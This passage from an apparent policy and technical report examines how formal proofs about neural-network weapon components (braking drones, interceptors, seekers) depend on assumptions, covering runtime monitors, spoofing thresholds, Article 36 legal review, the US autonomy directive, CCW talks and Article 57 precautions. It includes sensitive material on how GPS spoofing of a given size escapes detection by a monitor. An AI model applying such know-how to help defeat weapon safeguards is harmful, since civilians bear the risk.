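The confidence figures are also less conservative than the theorem requires. Each is the median over all the tiles, so half the tiles could fit worse, but the theorem requires the whole model to fit. If two tiles each have an independent 75% chance of fitting, the chance that both do is only 56%, and this model has hundreds of tiles. The median therefore isn't the 1 − γ in the formula, though it can still be a useful warning sign.

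The proved success rate also depends on the size of the tiles. In a separate test, from a starting position the paper doesn't state, the rate was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide and 99.98% with tiles half as wide. Confidence in the model fell from 46% to 41% with the smaller tiles. A low proved rate may therefore reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous system.

The second case study is the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. A neural network estimates the car's position from noisy pictures. The proved chance of reaching the top within 200 steps was 99.91% from each of the two reported starting states. But in both, the car starts close to the top at or near its maximum speed, so it needs only about three or four steps. Peper and colleagues then validated the model with 50 more runs in the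 same environment, so this case doesn't show whether the method would detect a change in the pictures.

The mountain car has two state variables and needed 1,008 tiles. A vehicle with six variables, each divided into 30 parts, would need 729 million, and each tile needs its own data. Peper and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest using larger tiles where detail matters less, or a continuous model instead of tiles.

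For a military user, the need for new data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The method requires pairs of true and estimated states from the new environment, so a force would have to fly the same sensor over the area, or a very similar one, and find out afterwards what was there. It might manage this for an area it already patrols, but probably not for a first strike deep in enemy territory. Reconnaissance flights and earlier missions could supply some data, provided the enemy hadn't changed its camouflage or jamming since. An advantage of the method is that tiles with little new data tend to get low confidence, so missing data isn't mistaken for a good result, although the median can hide such tiles if there are only a few.

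### Watching the assumptions in flight

A runtime monitor is a small program that runs alongside the main one and raises an alarm if an assumption seems to be false. Păsăreanu and colleagues built one from the weakest assumption they had calculated for TaxiNet, the taxiing system. It uses only the network's reports to work out what the controller will do and to track where the modelled aircraft must be as a result.

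Suppose the aircraft is in the centre of the taxiway, but the network reports that it is on the left. The controller turns right, which takes the modelled aircraft into the right-hand band, pointing further right. Only a left turn is now safe. If the next report would make the controller do anything else, the monitor stops the aircraft before the controller can act on that report.

The monitor has only 301 states even when the taxiway is divided into 101 bands, so it can run on almost any computer. Păsăreanu and colleagues also added it to a model of the full system that included the network's measured error rates, and a model checker confirmed that the aircraft never broke either safety limit. However, the monitor's only information about the taxiway comes from the network it is checking, so it can't detect wind drift that the network misses.

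Other monitors look at the images themselves. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway during landing, and distinguish three kinds of monitor:

- Some check that operating conditions, such as position or weather, are within the limits the system was designed for.
- Some check whether an image is unlike the training images.
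- Some look for signs, in the network's outputs or internal values, that its answer is wrong.

Checking operating conditions is the closest match to a proof, because conditions such as speed and altitude can be compared directly with the set of inputs the proof covers. It works less well for images, because nobody can write down such precise limits for them. According to Dario and colleagues, unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error. A network may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

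Looking for wrong answers is more direct, but neural networks are often confident when they are wrong. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitoring for self-driving cars, also points out that an object detector that misses an object completely may produce no detection at all. If a seeker missed a civilian bus in this way, a monitor that relies on confidence scores would have no score to check. Comparing several sensors can help, but *TRIM* notes that adding sensors only for monitoring isn't always worth the cost in production cars. The same is probably true of cheap munitions.

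### Combining several monitors

An alarm about one assumption doesn't show how far to trust the whole guarantee. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, give the example of an unfamiliar image of a stop sign, which may or may not invalidate a proof that a car won't crash. Their method turns several monitors into a single confidence in the guarantee:

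1. Verify the system and write down which assumptions are enough for safety, for example "A₁ and A₂".
2. Build a monitor that estimates the probability of each assumption, and calibrate it on past runs. In a calibrated monitor, an assumption that gets 80% is true about 80% of the time.
3. Combine the estimates. If safety needs both assumptions, the simplest rule is to multiply, so 90% and 80% give 72%.

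They tested the method on two simulated systems. The first was the mountain car again, this time with noisy measurements instead of pictures. A₁ was that its starting position and sensor noise were within the verified range, and A₂ was that it moved as modelled. A₂ was false on about half the runs because the hill was steeper than modelled. The second system was an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline, from a DARPA challenge problem. A₁ was that its position and heading were within the verified range, and A₂ was again that it behaved as modelled. A₂ was false on about a third of the runs because a fin stuck.

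In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a monitor gives higher confidence to a moment followed by a safe outcome than to one followed by an unsafe outcome. Guessing would score 50%. "Overstatement" is the largest number of percentage points by which the monitor's confidence exceeded the actual rate of safe outcomes.

| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: overstatement | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Underwater vehicle: overstatement |
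|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ only | 70% | 46 | 80% | 32 |
| A₂ only | 67% | 44 | 66% | 32 |
| Product of both | 78% | 18 | 82% | 18 |

Multiplying helped, especially by reducing overconfidence, but an overstatement of 18 points is still large for a safety decision. The mathematical guarantee is even weaker. For the car, one monitor's estimates were off by up to 16 points and the other's by up to 32, so a combined confidence of 90% guarantees only about a 43% chance that both assumptions hold.

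Ruchkin and colleagues also tried penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overstatement but raised the average error from 11 to 31 points, because the monitor became too pessimistic. For the car, it barely changed the overstatement. They suggest using such monitors as "an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety".

The method works best when a broken assumption usually leads to failure. Here, when the assumptions were false, outcomes were safe only 18% of the time for the car and 6% for the underwater vehicle. The link was much weaker for the laser-steered car, whose verified controllers were safe in 67% of runs in the corridor with uncovered reflective surfaces. A perfect monitor of that sensor model would have stopped many runs that were going to end safely.

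Multiplying also treats the assumptions as independent. If one event can break both, the product understates the chance that both hold, which is a cautious mistake. But assuming independence overstates safety when only one of two sensors needs to work. If each works 90% of the time and they fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. If the same jammer disables both, that figure is still 90%. The theoretical error bounds cover only two monitors at a time, and a weapon would probably need more.

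### False alarms and missed detections

Suppose the braking drone compares its satellite position with an estimate from another source, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold. All the figures here are invented. Without spoofing, the difference is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 m. Spoofing adds 20 m to the difference. An enemy spoofs 100 out of 1,000 flights, and the drone makes the comparison once per flight.

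| Alarm threshold | False alarms in 900 normal flights | Missed detections in 100 spoofed flights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 286 | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 m | 41 | 2 |
| 15 m | 2 | 16 |

No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed spoofing, and the best choice depends on how common spoofing is. If the enemy spoofs only 10 flights in 1,000, a 10 m threshold produces about 45 false alarms and 10 correct ones, so about four in five alarms are false.

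Repeated checks make false alarms more likely during a flight. With the 10 m threshold and an independent check every minute, about 75% of normal half-hour flights would have at least one false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses this by varying the alarm boundary on a schedule designed for a mission of fixed length. Such a schedule could suit munitions, whose flight times are usually short and roughly known.

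The drone could also average four independent readings, which with a 10 m threshold brings both error rates below one in 10,000. But if the readings are a second apart, the drone travels 90 m between the first and the last, which is more than its stopping distance.

Ruchkin and colleagues write that "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not". That is reasonable for a car that can pull over, but an interceptor that aborts because of a false alarm lets the incoming missile through. A weapon's designers therefore have to decide how bad each kind of error is before they choose an alarm threshold.

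### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor that relies on a deceived sensor may be deceived too, so it needs a second source that the enemy can't manipulate in the same way, as in the comparison above. An enemy could still use a smaller shift. With a 10 m threshold, an 8 m shift breaks the proof's 5 m assumption and escapes detection about two-thirds of the time, but it would make the drone overshoot by only 3 m.

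Designers can therefore make the proof allow for errors up to a size that the monitor reliably catches. In the example, the comparison detects a shift of 25 m more than 99.8% of the time. If the proof allows for an error of 25 m instead of 5 m, the drone has to brake at a measured distance of 106 m instead of 86 m. The proof then covers errors up to 25 m, and larger ones nearly always trigger the alarm. The combined guarantee is statistical and depends on the second source staying accurate, but it no longer requires the enemy to stay within a limit that nobody can check.

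A correct alarm can also come too late. The drone needs 81 m to stop, so an alarm 70 m from the boundary can't prevent it from crossing. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that looks ahead. It is for controllers that come with a learned certificate, a function meant to show that the system stays safe. During operation, the monitor verifies the certificate's conditions for the states the system could soon reach, and triggers a fail-safe before the system leaves the certified region. In a satellite rendezvous case study, it kept the satellite safe and needed little extra computing.

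A monitor that looks ahead can catch dangers that follow from the vehicle's own motion, but it can't predict when an enemy will switch on a spoofer. It also requires a safe alternative, and some munitions may not have one near the end of their flight. A falling bomb can't stop, and steering it away only changes where it lands. For such weapons, monitoring is useful only before the last point at which an abort is still safe, and the proof has to cover the rest of the flight without relying on a monitor.

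Monitors also depend on assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor is valid only if the system correctly turns physical conditions into the events the monitor checks. For example, the rule "abort if a person is within 50 m of the target" depends on a detector that finds the person. Monitors also depend on how they were calibrated. One calibrated on runs where a fin sticks a third of the time may give misleading probabilities for a fleet where fins almost never stick.

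Ruchkin and colleagues mention monitoring the assumptions of other monitors as a longer-term goal. This doesn't have to lead to an endless series of monitors if each one relies on something simpler than what it checks. At Dhahran, for example, a monitor could have raised an alarm when the Patriot's clock count reached 720,000, after 20 hours, without relying on the faulty conversion into seconds.

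## What can a conditional proof contribute to the legal review of a weapon?

Some of a proof's assumptions cannot be checked during a mission, so someone has to decide what to do about them before the weapon enters service. The legal review of new weapons is a natural place to decide this, because its purpose is to find the circumstances in which using a weapon would be unlawful.

### What Article 36 requires

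When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires it to determine whether the protocol, or any other international law that binds the state, would prohibit using the weapon, means or method "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that the state must keep a weapon off the battlefield if the law would prohibit every use, and must restrict how its forces use the weapon if the law would prohibit only some uses.

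Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but review new weapons anyway. The US does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states regardless of which treaties they have joined. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) derives a separate duty to review weapons from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to ensure respect for the law of war. Buchan agrees that this duty exists but considers it narrower, requiring a review only before a weapon enters service and only against the law of war.

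A state that buys a weapon has to do its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's review, so a supplier's proof is only evidence for the buyer's reviewers to examine. Buchan doesn't expect the reviewing lawyers to be engineers, but they need a good grasp of the technology and may have to consult the company that developed it. That company wants to sell the weapon, which is a good reason to have an independent expert read the proof.

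The review covers a weapon's other components as well as its warhead. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that a review of a missile must consider its targeting sensor. A reviewer who receives a proof about a missile's steering network can therefore also ask for evidence about the sensor model.

States differ on when a modified weapon counts as new. Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability, and Australia's guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their service life. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. One example of a change that is not material is making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel, but that could change how quickly the drone brakes, so a proof about braking would need checking again. Retraining a network or converting it to 8-bit integers produces a program that the old proof doesn't cover,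 even if the weapon's purpose stays the same. A legal approval can therefore remain in force after the proof it relied on no longer applies. Reviewers could prevent this by approving a particular program file, identified by its hash, instead of a product.

### What a reviewer learns from a proof

Reviewers first look for a treaty or customary rule that bans or restricts the kind of weapon under review, and a proof about a neural network will rarely help with that. They then turn to general rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective. The braking drone's proof is relevant here, because a weapon that provably stays inside its authorised area is easier to direct and control. But the proof does not address the risk to any civilians inside that area.

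A conditional guarantee divides circumstances into those where its assumption holds and those where it doesn't, which seems to match the phrase "in some or all circumstances" quite well. However, this division doesn't separate lawful from unlawful use. If the assumption holds, the reviewer knows that the drone will stop before the boundary, which is only one requirement of lawful use. If the assumption fails, the drone may overshoot, and the legal significance of that depends on whether a village or an empty field lies beyond the boundary.

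A proof can partly solve one problem that Buchan raises. Even if a network distinguishes combatants from civilians very accurately in tests, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain its accuracy. A proof gives a reason to expect one specified behaviour across a whole set of inputs, but it doesn't explain how the network tells combatants from civilians.

Buchan also warns that systems that keep learning in service may develop behaviour that never appeared in tests. A reviewer who relies on a proof should require the weights to stay fixed, because the proof wouldn't cover new ones.

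### Is jamming part of expected use?

Under the ICRC's commentary on the protocol (1987) and its guide to legal reviews (2006), both cited by Buchan, reviewers need only consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not its possible misuse. This leaves it unclear how they should treat jamming, which isn't misuse, because the people using the weapon have done nothing wrong, but isn't exactly use either.

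On a narrow reading, expected use means what the weapon's own side plans to do with it, and the enemy's response is a matter for the commander. This reading has some merit. Buchan notes that some rules, including proportionality, depend heavily on context, and that commanders usually know the situation best. The narrow reading also keeps the review manageable, since there is no limit to the tricks an enemy might try.

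On a broad reading, expected use includes the conditions a force expects to fight in. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whom Buchan quotes, writes that reviewers must consider the environment in which a state intends to use the weapon. Backstrom and Henderson, in a 2012 article on new technology and Article 36, argued that lawyers need to know how forces will use a weapon in practice, and should use that knowledge to write guidelines that deal with its technical problems. Neither statement settles the question of jamming, but a lawyer who followed either one could hardly ignore jamming.

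Buchan doesn't explicitly choose between the readings but treats enemy interference as a matter for the reviewer, such as when an enemy alters the appearance of a school bus so that a weapon mistakes it for a military vehicle. Technical experts have to satisfy the reviewers that the system is predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to impose strict conditions, such as allowing only defensive use, allowing use only in stable environments, or requiring direct human control at all times. There would be little reason for such conditions if interference lay outside the review.

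State practice is hard to assess because most reviews are secret. At an expert meeting in 2023, some participants said that people who use an autonomous weapon must understand the conditions for which reviewers assessed it, and gave "threat context" as an example. The American directive described below explicitly requires testing against an enemy's countermeasures.

The broad reading is more convincing for known threats than for a decoy of a kind that nobody has seen or predicted. Spoofing from Kaliningrad was diverting drones in 2026, so a reviewer could hardly call it unexpected for a drone that will fly over the Baltic. Damage can be treated the same way. Tests and service records show how often fins stick and lenses crack, so a reviewer can expect some weapons to fly with those faults, even without knowing which ones.

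If jamming is part of expected use, a proof that assumes a position error of at most 5 m covers only part of that use. This doesn't make the weapon unlawful. Many guided weapons become less accurate under jamming, and a reviewer's main concern is what they hit when that happens. A jammed drone that ditches in the sea is much less concerning than one that selects a new target. So the reviewer also needs evidence of how the drone behaves when the assumption fails, and most of it will have to come from tests.

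### Turning assumptions into restrictions

Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist so that they deploy it only in conditions where it works. Australian reviewers can similarly find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". States can then write the conditions into the weapon's operating procedures or the rules of engagement.

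A proof's assumptions can serve the same purpose, and many of them have exact limits. The table gives invented restrictions for the earlier examples of the braking drone and the interceptor.

| Assumption | Evidence | Who checks it | Resulting restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone can brake at 6 m/s² | Braking tests with every payload | Ground crew, before launch | Carry only tested payloads, and don't fly in icing conditions |
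| The drone flies at 30 m/s or less | Flight tests of its speed limiter | The drone, in flight | None for the commander, because the software enforces the limit |
| The position error is at most 5 m | Test flights with and without jamming | Operators before launch, and a monitor in flight | Don't launch without a second source of position |
| The drone carries the verified program | Hashes of the two files | Maintenance staff, after every update | Don't fly if the hashes differ |
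| The target can't turn harder than 4 g | Intelligence on each type of target | Intelligence staff, at set intervals | Use the interceptor only against listed types |

A restriction has to be specific enough for a crew to apply, unlike the 1991 warning to Patriot users about "very long run times". Where possible, it's better to build the restriction into the weapon, as in the second row, so nobody has to remember it under fire. As an alternative to instructions, the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, whom Buchan also quotes, mentions construction changes that make certain uses impossible.

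Several mild restrictions can also combine to rule out most uses of a weapon. If a weapon has ten conditions of use, and each holds on 90% of occasions independently of the others, all ten hold on only about 35% of occasions. Crews who can rarely use a weapon within its conditions may start to ignore them. A reviewer could reduce that risk by separating the conditions that protect civilians from those that only protect the weapon's performance.

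### Assumptions that cannot become orders

Commanders can follow a restriction only if they can tell whether its condition holds when they have to decide. They can see whether it is raining or look up a drone's payload, but they can't follow "don't launch if the satellite signal is counterfeit", because a good counterfeit looks genuine.

Assumptions about images are at least as hard to turn into orders. If a proof covers every picture that a particular image generator can produce, the corresponding order would be "use the seeker only where its images will match ones the generator could produce". Nobody could apply that order by looking at the terrain. An order to attack only where the sensor's errors follow the same distribution as in test flights has the same problem, because checking it would take many measurements at the target, as Peper and colleagues showed. Commanders also can't control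 the sequence in which a processor adds numbers, although engineers can deal with that before delivery.

Reviewers can sometimes substitute a condition that people can check. For example, they could forbid launches within range of any known spoofing transmitter. But Lithuania put the range of the Russian transmitters it counted at up to 450 km, and a circle of that radius covers about 636,000 km², slightly more than the area of Ukraine. The rule would be clear and easy to follow, but it would make the drone useless in the war it was bought for.

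It is often better to change the design so that the proof no longer needs the assumption, for example by adding independent position sensors or a larger braking margin. If neither is practical, the reviewers must rely on tests and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Buchan accepts that reviewers who can find no adequate condition may have to conclude that nobody can use the weapon lawfully.

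### The American rules

Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, but the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* is much more specific than the article about enemy action. It requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that autonomous weapons will function as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of "failure" includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys, as well as by human error and faulty code, so a developer can't exclude a failure from the record because an enemy caused it. The definition also makes clear that the aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing missions, so a weapon that avoided unintended attacks by never firing wouldn't meet it.

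A proof that assumes no jamming can't meet this requirement alone, but it could support part of the case if the developer also tests what happens under jamming.

The directive's rule on ending engagements applies to time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A developer could include a proof's assumptions among those constraints, so that the weapon breaks off its attack or consults the operator when an assumption fails. This works for an assumption about speed, which the drone can measure. But a spoofed drone that wrongly calculates that it is inside the authorised area would continue its attack, because it could not detect the error from its own data.

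Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some systems, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected and certain operator-supervised defences against incoming attacks. An interceptor that protects a base might therefore avoid the senior review, but it would still need testing and a legal review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but that waiver doesn't cover testing or legal review.

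An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, its environment or the enemy's expected countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. It makes sense to apply the same rule to proofs, because the assumption about position error may fail if an enemy introduces stronger spoofers, even if nobody has changed the weapon. The military must also monitor for changes in the design or environment that call for more testing.

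Proofs fit less well with another requirement, that tests before fielding show developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Armies in Ukraine have had to change their weapons repeatedly, but every change to the verified program makes its proof out of date. The camera-based braking analysis by Akinwande and colleagues took about six weeks on one graphics processor. More processors would shorten that, but a force that updates its drones weekly would still struggle to keep such a proof current. A proof about a small, separate program, such as one that only brakes the drone, is easier to maintain. Developers can retrain the main network without redoing that proof, as long as the braking program, its inputs and the drone's movement stay within the proof's assumptions.

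### The Senate text and the testing office

The directive is a policy that the department can rewrite without Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put parts of it into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft would give the existing review process a statutory basis and specify criteria for verification and testing. Both chambers still have to pass the same text before it can go to the president.

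The draft would also require weapons to record their target-selection data and logic, and would require reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses to be collected centrally. These records could show whether a proof's assumptions hold in service. For example, a developer who assumed a position error of at most 5 m could check how often real drones exceeded it, provided the records included an independent measurement of the drones' positions.

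Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that these weapons function as expected against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. With fewer staff and test flights, the office might have to rely more on developers' evidence, including proofs. That would be a poor use of proofs, because independent testing is the best way to find out whether their assumptions are true.

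### The British approach

Britain is a party to the protocol, so Article 36 binds it. Its Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. JSP 936 covers military AI in general and sets out how to apply five ethical principles the ministry announced in 2022. One principle requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and calls for continued testing as systems learn or move into new contexts.

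The American directive deals specifically with autonomy in weapons and names jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure. The British reliability principle is broader, but it raises a similar question about whether a proof's assumptions hold where the weapon is used. A proof might help demonstrate reliability in the setting where developers collected their data, but they would have to check its assumptions again if the drone moved from a desert range to a European winter.

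### What Geneva decided

States have spent years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts certain kinds of weapons. The treaty's group of governmental experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

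EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, argues that Article 36 could require states to review equipment that isn't a weapon, if everything capable of contributing to an attack counts as part of the weapon system. In a network of sensors and weapons, one sensor might find the target, a computer elsewhere might confirm it, and a third unit might attack. Different units might take on these roles the next day. It would also be hard to prove anything about such a network, because a proof needs a fixed model of the system and nobody may know in advance which sensor will supply the data.

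Drafts of the report by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) contained several provisions that would affect proofs. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a draft ban on using autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also supported requirements for predictable and reliable targeting and for testing in realistic and variable environments. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for testing and realistic simulations so that states understand weapons' limits "in their expected use". That draft didn't mention mathematical proof or specify whether expected use includes jamming.

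The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Its example of a target this would exclude is a civilian bus that carries soldiers but may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. This is close to the earlier case of the two identical trucks, where no proof about the network could help. The limit would avoid many such cases, although the weapon would still have to recognise a tank.

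The convention's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. According to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, nearly 100 countries had supported negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the US and others opposed a specific mandate to do so. The text was weakened overnight, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Under the version at about 2:00, states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 both had been removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026) reports that they plan to spend two years on it.

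Switzerland's foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, while Løvold sees it as a failure that gives Russia and the US a veto over binding rules. The conference did not decide what the instrument will contain or whether any of it will be legally binding. Article 36 still binds its parties, and there is still no international standard for how much evidence a review needs or how reviewers should treat a proof.

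### Can a proof replace testing?

The best argument for using proofs in a review is that tests are bad at ruling out rare failures. A weapon that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 independent tests in a row about 5% of the time. An enemy who knows what triggers the failure could also make it happen far more often. A proof covers every input in its set, including the ones an enemy would look for. The ACAS Xu collisions that simulations missed show that this coverage matters in practice.

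The main argument against using conditional proofs in a review is that people may trust them too much. "Proved" sounds final, and a lawyer who can't read the proof may not realise how much it depends on the sensor model. Secrecy makes this worse, since outside experts can't point out a missing assumption in a classified review. Developers may also choose to prove whatever is easiest, and a long list of proved properties can distract reviewers from what the weapon will hit.

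Test results are conditional too. A hundred successful flights over a dry range show little about flights in fog, and test reports don't always list every condition that mattered. But a test uses the actual weapon, so it can reveal a problem that nobody thought to include in a model. For example, shiny surfaces in the corridor made the laser-steered cars crash, whether or not anybody had written down an assumption about reflections.

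Proofs are therefore most useful when they change what the testers do. If a proof covers the braking program for every distance and speed in a given range, the testers have less need to fly the drone at hundreds of those combinations. They could use the flights to measure position errors under jamming or how the drone brakes with a full payload. Cancelling the flights instead would save money but lose the evidence on which the proof depends.

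### Keeping the conditions visible

Lawyers and officials often see only a summary of the technical evidence, which can easily leave out a proof's conditions. An assurance case is one way to prevent this. It is a structured argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims and links each of those to evidence. British military safety standards already require something similar, called a safety case, which must show that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

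For the braking drone, the main claim might be "in approved conditions, the drone stays inside its authorised area". The proof shows that this follows if several smaller claims are true, and each of them needs its own support:

- **The drone carries the verified program.** The hashes match.
- **It can brake at 6 m/s².** Engineers tested it with every approved payload, but not with ice on the airframe.
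- **It starts braking within 0.2 s.** Engineers measured the delay on the actual processor, including when it was hot.
- **Its position error is at most 5 m.** Test flights support this without jamming. There is no evidence for flights under spoofing.

Setting the claims out like this makes the gaps in the second and fourth easy to see. The reviewer can ask for more tests or turn each gap into a restriction. It also shows that the proof's certainty adds little to the weaker claims around it. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of these four claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%, even though the proof contains no mistakes.

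An assurance case can also show when an approval needs to be reviewed again. Each claim can have a named person responsible for it and a date by which they must recheck it. If the number of spoofing transmitters rises, the person responsible for the fourth claim has to withdraw it or find new evidence, and everyone can see that the main claim depends on it. This works much better if engineers keep updating the case after the weapon enters service.

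Assurance cases can create false confidence too. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Its producers had left about 40% of the hazards "open", or unresolved. Officials accepted the case anyway, partly because many people assumed the aircraft was safe given its long service record.

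## What legal weight does the proof keep when battlefield conditions break its assumptions?

Reviewers consider how forces might use a weapon. After an attack goes wrong, courts and inquiries examine a single use of the weapon, and much depends on what the people responsible knew beforehand. If a proof's assumption was false, the proof shows nothing about how the weapon behaved, but it may still help show whether a commander had good reason to trust it.

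Suppose the braking drone has orders to attack vehicles inside its authorised area, where reconnaissance has found only enemy forces. A village begins just past the boundary. An enemy spoofer shifts the drone's measured position by 40 m, so the drone stops 35 m beyond the boundary, calculates that it is still inside, and destroys a farmer's truck with the farmer in it. The proof assumed a position error of at most 5 m. The law would treat these four commanders differently:

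- One had read that morning that drones in the area were seeing errors of 40 m, and launched anyway.
- One knew about the 5 m limit but didn't open the daily jamming report, which described the errors.
- One made every available check, but the enemy switched on a new spoofer after the launch.
- One had never heard of the limit, because headquarters had left it out of the manual.

### What precautions are feasible?

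Article 57 imposes a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

The protocol doesn't define "feasible". Britain and several other states declared when they joined that the word means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. The test is therefore what people could have done before the attack with the information they had or could reasonably have obtained.

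Lawyers often trace this principle to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who destroyed much of northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American military court at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it found his mistake reasonable given the information he had. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a research paper from the Asser Institute, applies the same principle to commanders who use AI.

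A written assumption affects what is feasible because it shows what to check. Without the 5 m limit, a commander might have no reason to open a jamming report. Once the limit is written down, a commander who skips the report has probably breached Article 57, because opening it takes a minute and could prevent a death. A commander who knew about the errors and launched anyway has an even weaker case, unless there was an urgent military reason and no better weapon was available.

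The commander who made every check met the duty at launch, but the duty may continue afterward. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, accepts that nobody can call back some attacks once they have begun, such as a missile in flight. But he argues that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel an attack in response to evidence from outside or from their own sensors. If headquarters detects the new spoofer while the drone is still searching and the radio link works, somebody has to recall the drone. If jamming has also cut the link, recall isn't feasible, but programming the drone to return when it lost contact may have been.

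The commander who never heard of the limit also has a good defence, because nobody can check a condition they don't know about. The next question is whether headquarters is responsible. Jensen reads "those who plan or decide" broadly, to include senior commanders and the people who research, produce, review and approve a weapon. States disagreed about these words when they negotiated the protocol. The Swiss delegation feared that the wording would burden junior soldiers with duties that belonged to the high command. The official commentary accepts that junior officers sometimes have to make such decisions, but adds that the high command must instruct them adequately, which it has hardly done if the army leaves a known limit out of the manual.

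Including engineers is more doubtful. Someone who chose the 5 m figure years earlier didn't plan this attack in any ordinary sense, and may never have known that the drone would fly near a village.

### When is an attack indiscriminate?

Article 51 of the same protocol bans attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. The two most useful precedents on weapon error come from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), and both concern unguided artillery or rockets rather than software.

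On 2 and 3 May 1995, Milan Martić, president of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb. Each rocket, an M-87 Orkan, could carry 288 bomblets with 420 pellets apiece. Its maximum range was 50 km, and the launchers stood 47 to 51 km from the city. At maximum range the rocket could miss by about 1,000 m in any direction, and its bomblets then spread over two hectares. The attackers' report for the first day named three targets: the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport. Only the airport was hit, when one bomblet landed in a parking lot. The two days of attacks killed seven people and injured 214.

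The trial judges in ICTY (2007) found that the Orkan, fired from that distance, could not hit specific targets, so it didn't matter whether Zagreb contained military ones. They inferred from the nature of the weapon and Martić's knowledge of its effects that he had wilfully attacked civilians. They noted that people involved already knew the effects by 2 May, and that news coverage had removed any doubt about those effects before the second day's attack. The tribunal sentenced Martić to 35 years for this and other crimes in its final verdict in 2008, according to tportal's *Ruling in Perisic case second ICTY verdict for artillery attacks on Zagreb* (2011).

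The other case concerned General Ante Gotovina, whose Croatian forces shelled Knin and three other towns in August 1995. SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, reports that the trial judges found that 600 shells hit Knin on the first day and 300 more were fired on the second. The judges treated every impact within 200 m of a legitimate target as consistent with a lawful attack and every impact farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate one. The table compares the 200 m figure with the evidence the judges had, as the appeal judgment, ICTY (2012), describes it.

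| Source of the figure | Weapon and distance | Error |
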